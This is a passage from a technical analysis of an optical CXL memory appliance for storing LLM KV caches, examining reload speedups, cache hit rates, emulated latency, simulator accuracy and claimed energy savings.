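In this formula, b is the number of prompts in the batch, s is the length of each prompt in tokens, and P is the number of parameters. H is the number of attention heads, D is the size of each head, and L is the number of layers. R is the number of operations the GPUs complete per second. It replaces the paper's MFU, the fraction of the GPUs' rated speed in use, because dividing by a fraction would not give a time in seconds. K is the fixed overhead of finding the cache, allocating memory and starting the transfer, and α is the time to load one token's share of the cache.

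The term 2sP covers the computation for passing every token through the model's parameters, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The s² term covers attention.

Larger models gain more from reloading because the arithmetic for recomputing the cache grows with the number of parameters, while the cache itself grows far more slowly. The paper instead attributes the larger gain to the 405B model's larger cache and the combined bandwidth of eight GPUs. That explanation is weak, because a larger cache takes longer to load and eight GPUs also speed up recomputation.

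Prompt length matters because a long prompt spreads the fixed overhead over more tokens and because attention takes up a growing share of the recomputation. The engineers emphasize attention and say that it catches up with the rest of the work at about 20,000 tokens in LLaMA 405B. Their own formula gives about 196,000 tokens, which is longer than any prompt they tried with this model. At 100,000 tokens, attention accounts for only about a third of the work and raises the computation per token by half. Most of the increase from 2.7 to 100 must therefore come from spreading the overhead, which larger batches also do.

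Maverick and Scout gained less than LLaMA 405B despite their much longer prompts. They are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. According to Meta, both use about 17 billion parameters per token, so apart from attention they need about 1/24 as much arithmetic per token as LLaMA 405B. But their cache per token is more than a third the size of LLaMA 405B's. Recomputing the cache therefore takes relatively little computation, while loading it still takes substantial time.

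This makes the 100-fold figure a weaker guide to current services, since many leading open models now use a mixture of experts. But some of them also compress their caches, which makes loading faster. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, but its cache is so small that the model does about two thirds as much computation per byte of cache as LLaMA 405B, so it might gain nearly as much from loading. Ding and colleagues leave testing DeepSeek's models to future work.

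### One 100,000-token prompt

At the measured 165 GB/s, the 48 GB cache for 100,000 tokens of LLaMA 405B loads from server memory in 0.29 seconds. If reloading is 100 times faster than recomputing, then recomputing the cache takes about 29 seconds. This is plausible because the formula gives about 122 quadrillion operations, which eight H200s could finish in that time at roughly half their rated speed.

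| Source of the cache | Bandwidth | Time | Speedup over recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed on eight H200s | – | about 29 s | 1 |
| Server memory, measured | 165 GB/s | 0.29 s | 100 |
| Appliance, PCIe 6 server | 128 GB/s | 0.38 s | about 77 |
| Appliance, PCIe 5 server | 64 GB/s | 0.75 s | about 39 |

A user would hardly notice the extra tenth of a second with a PCIe 6 server. For this prompt, the appliance would be almost as good as the server's own memory and far better than recomputing.

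The comparison slightly favors the appliance because it uses the server's measured rate but the appliance's theoretical limit. The eight GPUs' PCIe links are rated at 512 GB/s in total, but the server delivered only a third of that in the test. If software or the server's memory system caused the loss, loading from the appliance could also fall short of its rated speed. Marvell has also advertised a 370-fold gain at a million tokens, which is ten times the longest prompt in this paper's tests of the 405B model.

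These gains apply only to the time to first token. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform that runs AI models for its customers. The time to first token was usually only a fraction of the total time, most of which went to writing the answer. Reusing caches shortened the wait most for long inputs and made little difference for short ones.

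### How often real requests find a stored cache

In the benchmark, the second request is identical to the first, so the server has almost nothing left to compute. A live service has to recompute any part of the input that it hasn't stored. If a fraction h of the input is in the cache, and loading is S times as fast as recomputing, the overall speedup is:

1 / (1 − h + h/S)

When half the input is stored, even a 100-fold speedup in loading makes the whole prefill only about twice as fast. This is one reason the paper's simulation of whole conversations shows a 6.6-fold improvement rather than a 100-fold one.

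In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the KV cache could be reused in production traffic at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. With unlimited storage, 62% of the cache blocks in its consumer services and 54% of those in its business API would have been reusable. Earlier tests with synthetic requests had suggested more than 80%.

Agents can reuse much more. They call a model many times during a task, and each call usually repeats everything that came before and adds a little new text. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, about 96% of the input tokens for Claude and Codex came from caches.

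Agents don't always reuse much of their KV cache. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads and found potential hit rates from 20% for a research agent to 99% for a telecom support agent. The research agent made about 40 model calls per task but split them among about 33 separate lines of work that shared little text.

The table below shows how much faster prefill would be at these hit rates than with no stored caches. The values are calculated with the formula, using the benchmark's best speedups for LLaMA 405B and the 77-fold estimate for the appliance.

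| Traffic | Hit rate | Server memory | Appliance | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Business API | 54% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Consumer services | 62% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Coding agents | 96% | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Telecom support agent | 99% | 50 | 44 | 9 |

For consumer services, the type of storage barely matters, because the server spends most of its time computing new text. Memory has a large advantage over SSDs only when nearly all of the input is in the cache. These figures support a large, fast tier mainly for agents.

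The estimates are rough because they leave out fixed overheads and assume that every token takes the same time to recompute. New text normally comes at the end of a prompt, where each token has to attend to everything before it. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) showed that 8,000 new tokens take longer to process after 64,000 cached ones than on their own. The real gains would therefore be somewhat smaller.

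Averages also hide large differences between requests. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none of it. Long inputs tended to have less reuse than short ones on that platform, which is a drawback for the appliance because long inputs benefit most from reloading. The coding traces, by contrast, had very long inputs and very high reuse. An operator would need to know which kind of traffic it has to learn much from the benchmark.

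A service may also fail to reuse caches it has stored. Huang and colleagues replayed a trace from the coding agent Claude Code in which 98.3% of the blocks were reusable. Under heavy load, three existing storage systems reused only 71.1%, while the researchers' own software reused 91.6%. In systems that load caches through server memory, one cause was competition for staging space, which led the server to abandon some loads and recompute caches it already had on SSD. By the formula above, with the 100-fold speedup, going from 71.1% to 91.6% would raise the overall gain from about 3-fold to 11-fold, so better software could help more than a faster link.

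### How much memory those hits need

Since servers already keep recent caches in their own memory, the appliance has to earn its cost through additional hits.

Most reuse happens within minutes. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, about 80% of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 10 seconds, and 99% within 15 minutes. These figures include repeat requests that started a new conversation. At Alibaba, 80% of reuse came within 10 minutes in the consumer services and within 10 seconds in the business API.

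By a rough calculation, eight H200s running LLaMA 405B could fill a server's own 2 TB of memory with KV cache in about 13 minutes. At half their rated speed, the GPUs can process at most about 4,900 new tokens a second, which produces 2.5 GB of cache a second. Four copies of LLaMA 70B on the same GPUs could fill the memory in less than four minutes. An even share of the appliance would double both times. In practice, the memory would take longer to fill because the GPUs also spend time generating answers.

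With the 405B model, server memory alone would thus cover most of the reuse in these traces. The smaller model leaves more room for improvement, especially in chat. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Alibaba's consumer traffic, deleting caches after five idle minutes lost 27% of the hits within conversations, and deleting them after one minute lost 78%. Coding agents lose hits during pauses too. *TraceLab* reports a hit rate of 97.5% when an agent continues after running a tool, but 84.4% when a person sends the next message. In one session, ten minutes of inactivity led to a cache miss and a large new prefill. Extra memory could recover some of these hits, although part of the difference in hit rates may be because people add more new text.

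Keeping every cache for longer also wastes memory. Chen and colleagues found that with a 30-minute limit, caches from finished sessions took up 78 to 82% of the memory in three of the workloads. The server can't distinguish a finished conversation from a paused one unless the application signals the end. Such a signal would let an operator fit many more useful caches into the same memory.

Two of the studies conclude that most services don't need a very large cache. Wang and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 70B, serving Alibaba's consumer traffic, needed a cache about four times the size of the HBM left over for it, which ordinary server memory could supply. Liu and colleagues found that 1 TiB of cache was enough for simple eviction rules to work about as well as any practical alternative. In a replay of coding sessions, an ideal eviction rule with a cache of that size captured essentially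 all the possible reuse.

These conclusions may not hold for the appliance's intended customers. Alibaba's traces date from late 2024 and early 2025, when its multi-turn requests averaged about 6,000 tokens, compared with 219,000 in the Claude Code trace. One of the two services Liu and colleagues studied handled about one request every two seconds, and the coding replay kept 16 sessions active. A group of 16 servers would handle far more traffic, and the memory it needs grows with the number of active sessions.

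Newer models need less cache. Huang and colleagues calculated that the median request in the Claude Code trace needs 4.1 GiB in total across eight GPUs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. LLaMA 405B would need about 113 GB for a request of the trace's average length. A service that switched from LLaMA 405B to the DeepSeek model could keep roughly 25 times as many sessions in the same memory.

The evidence for sharing caches between servers is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that users rarely benefit from one another's caches, and the text that many sessions share is often small enough to copy to every server. In Alibaba's consumer traffic, Chen and colleagues found that 0.09 GiB could supply half of the hits between sessions. A set of document-search requests needed 443 GiB to supply half, so a common pool would save much more memory for those requests.

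Sharing can also help when a user's next request goes to a different server. Nixon and colleagues found that at busy times the platform spread a user's requests over many machines, which stored duplicate caches. They doubted that moving caches between machines was worthwhile, because a 27 GB cache takes 2.7 seconds to cross a 10 GB/s link. At the appliance's 128 GB/s, it would take about 0.2 seconds. But their simulations showed that sending each request to the server that already held its cache kept the load within 5 to 7% of even, partly because one-off requests could go to any server with room. Where traffic allows that, an operator could get much of the benefit of a shared pool by changing how it routes requests.

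## What emulation of the chip shows about speed

The loading-time estimates so far assume that the appliance reaches its rated speed. Ding and colleagues tested part of that assumption on a hardware emulator, a machine that reproduces a chip's behavior from its design.

### How the emulation worked

Engineers write a chip's digital design as code. An emulator spreads that code over many purpose-built processors and computes what every part of the logic would do in each clock cycle. Chipmakers can therefore test a whole system, including its software, before they have a working chip.

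But emulators are slow. Marvell's engineers used Siemens' Veloce Strato-M. Siemens' newer model runs at up to 5 MHz, according to the company's leaflet *Veloce Strato CS Emulation Platform*, and the Strato-M is probably slower. A finished chip of this kind would run at a gigahertz or more, so emulating one second of its operation would take at least several minutes.

Emulation in effect measures latency in clock cycles, which the engineers convert into nanoseconds using the chip's planned clock speed. The cycle count should be reliable because the emulator runs the chip's actual logic, but the conversion is accurate only if the manufactured chip reaches the planned speed. Emulators also handle only digital logic, so digital stand-ins have to replace the modulators, fibres and photodiodes. These stand-ins add no fibre delay or transmission errors unless the engineers include them, and Ding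 and colleagues mention neither.

The Strato-M is a cabinet that holds up to 64 boards of emulation chips and draws about 50 kW, according to Electronic Design. Marvell's engineers used a full cabinet to emulate a network card's chip and a memory module's chip, joined by 16 links. In a real appliance, those links would run from the card to 16 different modules. In the emulation, they all went to one module, so it could receive as much traffic as 16 servers would send it.

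The server existed only as software. QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, ran Linux and a small benchmark. A Siemens tool emulated the root complex, the part of a processor where its PCIe and CXL connections begin, and recorded when each request left and each reply arrived. The benchmark accessed the memory directly so that Linux would not add requests of its own to the record.

### Full bandwidth, probably from HBM

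One server's 128 GB/s can't saturate a module, so the engineers drove the links to their limit with traces, which are prepared sequences of requests. They measured the traffic between the module's chip and its memory. The 16 ports each sustained 25.6 GB/s, for a total of about 410 GB/s. The rate was the same for transfers from 32 bytes to 1 KB, whether the addresses were consecutive or random.

To achieve this, the engineers had to tune how the module spreads addresses over its memory. Certain bits of each address select the DDR5 channel, the HBM stack and the channel within that stack. A poor choice of bits sends too many requests to the same channel. One fixed setting worked for every access pattern they tried. They don't report results for addresses that advance in large regular steps, which can overload some channels under a fixed mapping, but this probably matters less for KV caches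 because software usually moves them in long blocks.

The module might not sustain this rate for data that it has to read from DDR5 instead of HBM. The 307 GB/s of DDR5-4800 would be too slow. Eight channels of DDR5-6400 could just reach 410 GB/s in theory, but memory never runs at its theoretical peak for long. DDR5 also delivers data in bursts of 64 bytes, so random 32-byte reads waste half of each burst. HBM would have more than enough bandwidth, since two stacks like those in the H200 would provide about 1,600 GB/s.

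The fastest small reads therefore almost certainly came from HBM, which means the traces mostly used data already stored there. Random reads across the full 2 TB would have found their data in HBM only about 3.5% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't give the size of the traces. They acknowledge that DDR5 alone can be too slow for some access patterns and rely on the HBM to keep the links full.

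HBM can't raise the sustained write speed, because every write also goes to DDR5. The paper gives no separate bandwidth figure for writes.

These gaps matter less for the version with network cards, which needs less than a third of the tested rate from each module when traffic is spread evenly. The result is good evidence that the chip's internal logic won't be the bottleneck in that version, but much weaker evidence that XPUs with optical chiplets could read the whole 32 TB at full speed.

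### Where the 283 nanoseconds go

For the basic latency test, the benchmark sent one write and then one read while the system was otherwise idle. The times break down as follows:

| Part of the trip | Read | Write | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the program to the root complex | left out | left out | – |
| CXL controller, request | 24 ns | 24 ns | simulation |
| From the controller to the memory and back | 212 ns | 153 ns | emulation |
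| CXL controller, response | 47 ns | 47 ns | simulation |
| Total | 283 ns | 224 ns | |

A quarter of the read time comes from simulation, in which software calculates how the circuit behaves. The engineers simulated the controller because they consider the simulation's cycle-level timing more accurate than the emulator's. They left out the time spent in the server because QEMU doesn't show how long a request takes to reach the root complex. On a real server, the total would also include the time a request takes to miss in the processor's caches and cross the processor.

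The 283 ns is probably a best case for the module too. If the benchmark read back data it had just written, which seems likely, the module could return it from HBM. A read that missed in HBM would also have to wait for DDR5.

Repeated runs differed by no more than 2 ns. That shows little about how steady the appliance would be in use, because the emulator is designed to behave identically each time.

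Celestial AI had previously quoted latencies close to and below the emulated result. Converge Digest reported about 300 ns from server to memory in 2025, and "measured" latencies of under 200 ns from chip to memory when Marvell announced the acquisition. The emulated read takes 212 ns even without the CXL controller, so the lower figure is presumably for a shorter path, such as a direct connection to an XPU.

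### Latency under load

CXL limits traffic with credits, which are permissions to send. A sender that has used up its credits must wait until the receiver returns some. The engineers sent more reads and writes than the card had credits for, so requests had to queue. Most reads then took 275 to 290 ns, and the slowest took 320 ns, only about 13% longer than a read on an idle card. Writes took 210 to 250 ns.

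Real pools can slow down much more. In *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling*, Guo, Shriver and Liu (2026) tested physical servers connected through a CXL switch from XConn. When other traffic nearly filled a server's CXL adapter, the latency of a single stream of reads rose from 230 to 1,624 ns. The slowdown began when the adapter was only 30% busy. A server using Marvell's appliance would still need an adapter, in this case the optical network card. The emulated host was too simple to show whether dozens of busy processor cores would cause the same problem in that card.

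Guo and colleagues also found that small reads took up to 6.9 times as long when they shared the switch with 4 KB requests. The optical design could avoid this delay because its fibre shuffle removes the shared switch, although requests from different servers still meet inside each module. The emulation can't show how much this helps because it had only one host.

### The claim of "over 50 percent" lower latency

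Marvell's headline result compares the appliance with Beluga, a functioning memory pool at Alibaba that connects servers through copper links and an XConn switch. Ding and colleagues put the appliance's average latency for a 64-byte access at 350 ns and Beluga's at 800 to 900 ns, which makes the appliance's latency 56 to 61% lower.

The two figures measure different things. Beluga's comes from physical servers and, as Ding and colleagues describe it, covers the trip from the processor to the pool. It includes the server's share of the delay, which the emulation left out. Beluga also uses CXL 2.0 over PCIe 5, while Marvell's design uses CXL 3.1 over PCIe 6, so part of the difference may come from newer electronics. The baseline is also slightly uncertain. *Beluga* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum of about 750 ns, and the reduction against that number would still be 53%.

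Ding and colleagues don't explain how the 283 ns from the idle test became 350 ns. Queuing probably isn't the reason, since even the slowest reads under load took about 320 ns. The extra 67 ns could be an allowance for the server's processor, for reads that miss the HBM, or for about seven metres of fibre. If it covers only one of these, the others would raise the real figure above 350 ns.

### How much the missing switch explains

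The gap between the two systems is 450 to 550 ns. Ding and colleagues estimate 70 to 500 ns per switch, so Beluga's switch could explain between about an eighth of the gap and nearly all of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 50 to 70 ns per switch, which would make the switch's share smaller.

*CXL Switch for Scalable & Composable Memory Pooling/Sharing* (Jiang, 2024) reports XConn's own comparison of memory attached directly to a server with the same memory behind the company's switch. The switch added about 220 ns of latency on two test platforms and about 240 ns with a Samsung memory module. It therefore probably accounts for around half of Beluga's disadvantage.

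| System | Switch | Latency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XConn's test platforms | no | 259 to 268 ns | measured |
| XConn's test platforms | yes | 478 to 487 ns | measured |
| Samsung module, XConn's test | no | 500 ns | measured |
| Samsung module, XConn's test | yes | 743 ns | measured |
| Guo and colleagues' pool | yes | 221 ns | measured |
| Beluga | yes | 750 to 900 ns | measured |
| Marvell's appliance | no | 350 ns | emulation and simulation |

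The Samsung module took 500 ns even without a switch, so much of the delay in a pool like Beluga can come from the memory devices and the server. Optical links would not remove that part of the delay. The appliance's advantage over a switched pool shrinks to about 27% when it is compared with XConn's faster test platforms.

Guo and colleagues measured 221 ns, which is lower than the appliance's emulated latency even though their setup includes a switch. That figure is surprisingly low, given that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) reports 200 to 300 ns for good CXL memory without a switch and over 500 ns for pooled memory. The server or the measuring method may explain part of the difference. Even without that result, Beluga is among the slower pools, and comparing the appliance with Beluga alone makes the appliance look better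 than a wider comparison would.

Electrical switches may also improve before the appliance is on sale. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (2023) projected that a switch would add 62 to 70 ns per round trip, less than a third of what XConn measured. Panmnesia, which makes competing CXL switches, argues that high switch latency is a trait of early products, according to StorageNewsletter's *Panmnesia Unveils Next-Stage CXL Switch and Controller* (2026). The company has pre-release chips, but the article gives no latency in nanoseconds to support the argument.

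### What 30 or 50 metres of fibre add

Each metre of fibre adds about 10 ns to a round trip. The table assumes that the 350 ns includes no fibre.

| Fibre length | Added delay | Total latency | Compared with Beluga's 800 to 900 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 ns | 350 ns | 56 to 61% lower |
| 30 metres | 300 ns | 650 ns | 19 to 28% lower |
| 50 metres | 500 ns | 850 ns | about the same |

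The claim that latency falls by more than half therefore holds only up to about 5 to 10 metres. Marvell advertises access in under 350 ns across racks up to 30 metres apart, but the fibre alone would account for 300 ns of that at 30 metres. The appliance can still span distances that Beluga's copper links can't, but not at the advertised latency.

A longer delay doesn't have to slow the loading of a KV cache if the server keeps enough reads in progress to cover the wait. To sustain 128 GB/s with a delay of 350 ns, the server needs about 700 reads of 64 bytes in progress at once, or about 45 KB of data. With 50 metres of fibre, it would need about 1,700 reads.

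Ding and colleagues don't say how many reads the network card can keep in progress. If the limit were 700, a server 50 metres away would get only about 53 GB/s, and a 3.3 GB cache would take 62 milliseconds to load instead of 26.

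## Simulations of whole AI systems

The emulator reproduced only one network card and one memory module, and it ran far too slowly to process even a short conversation with a large language model. To estimate what an AI service would gain from the appliance, the engineers used simulators, which calculate how long each piece of work should take. Celestial AI's study, published in July 2025, modeled a single imaginary processor with very fast access to all of the appliance's memory. Marvell's study, published in July 2026, modeled one ordinary server with the whole pool to itself. Marvell plans to sell a pool shared by up to sixteen servers, so a buyer would have to adjust both results.

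### CelestiSim and its accuracy

Ding and Diep used CelestiSim, their own analytical simulator, for the 2025 study. It uses a model's dimensions to calculate how much arithmetic each layer needs and how much data has to move, then converts both into time using the speeds of the processors, memory and network. It is fast because it doesn't follow individual requests through the hardware. According to the paper, more detailed simulators can take a day to model one second of operation.

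Hardware seldom reaches its rated speed, especially on small tasks. The engineers therefore measured how efficiently H100 and H200 GPUs move data and multiply matrices of different sizes, and built the results into their formulas. They then compared CelestiSim's predictions with real runs of LLaMA 70B on two to eight GPUs. Over 180 configurations, the mean error was 7.57%. (The batch sizes, text lengths and GPU counts in the paper would actually give 300 combinations, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

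That is good accuracy for such a simple model, but the test covered only one 70B model, on GPUs reading their own HBM, with conversations of up to 2,560 tokens. The study's main results are for much larger models, conversations of up to 8,192 tokens, and memory accessed over optical fibre. Ding and Diep acknowledge that they had no appliance to measure and that they applied the GPUs' efficiency figures to it.

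### One processor with 32 TB of memory

For LLaMA 405B, the study compared a standard Nvidia server with an imaginary machine:

| | Nvidia server | Simulated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8 H100s | 1 |
| Arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 8 × 1,979 | 1,979 to 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 × 3,350 GB/s | 26,800 GB/s |
| Memory | 8 × 80 GB | 32 TB |

At its highest setting, the simulated machine has the same total arithmetic throughput and bandwidth as the eight H100s. The differences are that it has fifty times the memory and does not have to split the model across GPUs.

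The simulated machine produced up to 3.66 times as many tokens per second as the H100 server and finished single requests up to 1.40 times as fast. Inputs and outputs were each either 128 or 4,096 tokens long. The 3.66 figure seems to come from requests with short inputs and long outputs, where the H100 server reached 13.6% of its rated arithmetic speed and the simulated machine 49.7%, a ratio of 3.65. Requests with short outputs gained less because they spent a larger share of their time on prefill, which extra memory does little to speed up.

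Part of the gain comes from larger batches. In each decode step, the processor reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, so a larger batch produces more tokens per read. LLaMA 405B takes up 405 GB at one byte per parameter, which leaves the eight H100s about 235 GB for KV caches. Eight H200s would have about 720 GB left. Ding and Diep left the H200 out of this comparison and wrote that it would not change the overall trends. But using H200s would probably have narrowed the gap considerably, since the H100 server's main limitation was its small memory.

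The rest of the gain comes from avoiding tensor parallelism, in which GPUs share the work on each layer. They have to add up their partial results, wait for one another, and repeat some operations that they can't divide. When the engineers profiled real GPUs, adding up results accounted for 38% of this overhead with two GPUs and 50% with eight. The simulation removes the overhead by assuming one very powerful processor. Several ordinary XPUs attached to the appliance would still have to divide a large model's computation and combine their results. Shared memory might reduce the overhead of that exchange, but the 405B comparison doesn't test this.

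The assumed bandwidth is a bigger problem. Ding and Diep describe the 26,800 GB/s as interconnect bandwidth, so the data has to reach the processor through the appliance's ports. The ports' advertised total is only 115 Tbps, or about 14,400 GB/s, and that probably counts both directions. The table shows the effect on one decode step, in which the processor has to read all 405 GB of weights.

| Connection | Bandwidth | Time to read the weights |
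|---|---|---|
| Simulated machine | 26,800 GB/s | 15 ms |
| All sixteen ports, advertised total | 14,400 GB/s | 28 ms |
| All sixteen ports, useful data in one direction | about 6,600 GB/s | 62 ms |
| One port | about 410 GB/s | 990 ms |

One processor would thus need about four times the one-way capacity of the whole appliance, and about 65 times that of a single port. The weights would fit in the modules' 1.1 TB of HBM, which could supply roughly 25,600 GB/s if its stacks are as fast as the H200's, but the ports can't carry that much data. Even if each link's bandwidth quadruples in the next generation, as the engineers expect, a single port would provide only about a fifteenth of what the simulation assumes.

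The same assumption weakens another of the study's findings, that the simulated machine had higher throughput on long answers with a quarter of the H100 server's arithmetic capacity. The smaller processor still read memory at 26,800 GB/s, eight times the rate of an H100, so the finding is not a strong argument for buying fewer GPUs.

Ding and Diep also simulated a model with 1 trillion parameters, for which the gains reached 7.04 times in throughput and 1.41 times in latency. A model of that size needs two H100 servers even at one byte per parameter. The baseline servers, joined by a 100 GB/s network link, used tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between them, so each held half of the layers. The weights left only about 280 GB of the servers' combined 1,280 GB free, so their batches must have been small, which probably explains much of the larger gain. Ding and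 Diep write that they configured the appliance's side "identically", with both kinds of parallelism. This is hard to reconcile with the single processor in their hardware table, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from less communication.

### Recommendation models

The largest speedup in the study is for recommendation models, which choose products or posts to show to a user. These models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item, user or other category. To make a recommendation, the server looks up many embeddings and combines them, a step called pooling. This requires little arithmetic but many reads from scattered memory locations.

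Ding and Diep simulated a 10 TB collection of embeddings, which would occupy 128 H100s. The appliance could hold all of it. Pooling was on average 22.8 times as fast as on GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and 28.3 times as fast as on GPUs connected by PCIe.

The workload suits a large shared memory better than decoding does, because GPUs bought only for their memory capacity have little computing to do. The simulation covers only pooling, but the paper's introduction presents the 22.8-fold speedup as a gain for whole recommendation models. If pooling took half the total time, speeding it up 22.8-fold would make the whole model about 1.9 times as fast.

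The study doesn't include a baseline of five servers with 2 TB of ordinary memory each, which could hold the same 10 TB. Only about 11% of the embeddings could fit in HBM, so the appliance's speed would depend on how often users request the same popular ones. Other lookups would be slow, scattered reads from DDR5.

### Where the energy savings come from

Ding and Diep also estimated the energy that GPUs use to exchange data while training models of 1 trillion to 96 trillion parameters. They report savings of about 60 to 90% with the Photonic Fabric. The calculation adds up the energy per bit at each stop along a route:

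energy per bit = sending adapter + every switch on the way + receiving adapter

For conventional hardware, they assume 65 picojoules per bit for an adapter and 35 for a switch. For the Photonic Fabric, they assume 5 for a transceiver and 25 for a switch. Within a tray, which is one server-sized unit in a rack, they assume 50 for NVLink and 10 for optics. The costs for typical routes are then:

| Route | Conventional, pJ per bit | Photonic, pJ per bit | Saving |
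|---|---|---|---|
| Within a tray | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| Through one switch | 65 + 35 + 65 = 165 | 5 + 25 + 5 = 35 | 79% |
| Through three switches | 65 + 105 + 65 = 235 | 5 + 75 + 5 = 85 | 64% |

These three calculations cover most of the reported range without any simulation of training. The savings in the study also closely follow the inputs. For the 1-trillion-parameter model, energy for tensor parallelism and for pipeline parallelism both fell to 18.6% of the baseline, even though tensor parallelism used sixteen times as much. Savings above 80% require the optical design to shorten the route as well. For example, if data that used to pass through a switch could stay within a tray, the energy would fall from 165 to 10 picojoules, a saving of 94%. Individual savings in the paper range from 52 to 94%.

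The estimate therefore depends on the assumed energy use of each part, and the adapter's is the least certain. The 5 picojoules for the optical transceiver seems a safe assumption, since Winterbottom reported 3.1 for the electronics and laser together. However, the 65 picojoules are for a complete adapter, such as a network card, which also has to process packets and communicate with the server, and Marvell's optical network card must do the same. If each end of the optical route used 30 picojoules instead of 5, the saving through one switch would fall from 79% to 48%. Some of the saving may also be available without the Photonic Fabric, since Ding and colleagues put the optical engines in Broadcom's newest network switch at about 5 picojoules per bit.

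The percentages also apply only to communication energy, but GPUs use most of their energy on arithmetic. For the 1-trillion-parameter model, the study's baseline uses about 5.1 megajoules to move data for each batch of 3,072 sequences. If the sequences have 2,048 tokens each and H100s run at half their rated speed while drawing 700 watts, the arithmetic for the same batch takes about 53 megajoules. On those assumptions, a 76% cut in communication energy would reduce the combined total by about 7%.

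Marvell now advertises a power saving of about 75% for optical networks between XPUs. That is close to the result for a route with one switch, but Marvell doesn't show a calculation on its product page.

### Ten-turn conversations on one server

The 2026 study by Ding and colleagues is closer to the product. It models an existing type of server, with eight H200s and 2 TB of its own memory, connected to the appliance at 128 GB/s, the limit of the optical network card. The server runs LLaMA 405B for a chatbot. Each conversation starts with the same 512 tokens of instructions and has ten turns, each adding 5,120 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output.

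The engineers used LLMServingSim, a simulator from the South Korean university KAIST. It follows requests as they arrive, wait, join a batch and produce tokens one step at a time. It bases the time for each layer of the model on measurements from H200s. When a request needs a stored KV cache, the simulator adds the time to load it from whichever memory holds it.

With the appliance, the mean time to first token stayed at 2,690 ms from 50 to 300 conversations. Without it, the mean rose to 8,156 ms at 100 conversations and to nearly 18 seconds at 300, 6.6 times as long as with the appliance. The share of input that the server found in a cache fell from 82% to 6.35%.

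These results agree with a calculation from the size of the cache. A finished conversation has 10 × (5,120 + 500) = 56,200 tokens. At 516 KB per token, its cache takes up 29 GB, so 2 TB of memory can hold about 69 conversations. The H200s' own HBM has room for about 11 more after the model's weights are loaded. The ordinary server can therefore hold 50 conversations but not 100.

The 82% hit rate also follows from the workload. Each turn repeats everything before it, so over ten turns roughly 82% of the input is text the server has already processed. Any store that could hold all the conversations would reach about the same rate. At 300 conversations, the server without the appliance computes 94% of its input instead of 18%, or 5.2 times as much. Longer queues and the extra computation attention needs for long prompts could account for the rest of the 6.6-fold difference.

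The hit rate falls so steeply partly because the simulated server always deletes the cache it has gone longest without using. If 100 conversations take turns and only 80 fit, this rule tends to delete each cache shortly before its user returns. A server that kept some conversations and never stored the others would do better. At 300 conversations, it could hold about a quarter of them and might get a hit rate of around 20% instead of 6.35%. Real users don't take turns so regularly, and Liu and colleagues found in tests of production traffic that simple deletion rules worked well with enough memory.

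A more serious omission is SSD storage. The simulated baseline recomputes every cache it deletes from memory, although reloading from SSD was faster for LLaMA 405B in the engineers' benchmark. The average turn reuses about 25,300 tokens, or 13 GB of cache. Loading that takes 0.1 seconds from the appliance and about 0.8 seconds from SSDs at the speed the benchmark implies. If nothing else changed, the time to first token would be about 3.4 seconds with SSDs, compared with 2.7 with the appliance and nearly 18 with recomputing. The 300 conversations need only 8.7 TB of storage. Requests competing for the drives would wait longer, but SSDs could probably provide most of the improvement in this test.

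The simulation also went up to only 300 conversations, which filled about a quarter of the appliance. Its 32 TB could hold about 1,100 of them. The appliance would therefore delay the sudden slowdown that comes from deleting caches until some larger number of conversations, which wasn't simulated, although Ding and colleagues write that it eliminates the slowdown.

Marvell's engineers give the simulator's average error as 1.9%. That figure comes from *LLMServingSim2.0* (Cho, Choi and Park, 2025), which tested the simulator on one or two RTX 3090 graphics cards running an 8B model and a small mixture-of-experts model, not on this kind of system, and listed support for CXL as future work. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that can model a CXL pool shared by several servers. Tests on larger systems, including H100s running LLaMA 70B, found an average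 error of 0.95%. In one test, two copies of a model shared a cache in ordinary server memory, and the simulator reproduced the memory use and hit rate almost exactly, so it probably handles caching correctly in general. But the tests had no CXL memory for comparison, and Marvell's engineers had no appliance, so the results would not show delays in the network card or its software.

### Sixteen servers instead of one

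The simulation gives one server the whole pool. If sixteen servers shared it equally, each would have 4 TB including its own memory, enough for about 138 of these conversations. At 300 conversations, every server would again have to delete and recompute caches, and the flat line in Marvell's results would end at less than half the load its engineers tested.

Servers would save little memory by reusing one another's caches, because different conversations in this workload share only the 512 tokens of instructions. The cache for those tokens takes up 0.26 GB, so storing it once instead of sixteen times would save about 4 GB, too little for even one more conversation.

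Uneven demand would also help. A server with 300 conversations needs 6.7 TB beyond its own memory, so the pool could support four such servers at a time while the other twelve used only their own memory.

The choice of model matters even more than the number of servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 needs less than a seventh as much cache per token as LLaMA 405B. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates about 8 KB per token for Kimi Linear, a smaller model in which only 7 of 27 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation. The other layers store a fixed amount per conversation, which the table leaves out.

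| Model | Cache per conversation | Conversations in 2 TB | Conversations in 4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 405B | 29 GB | 69 | 138 |
| LLaMA 70B | 18 GB | 109 | 217 |
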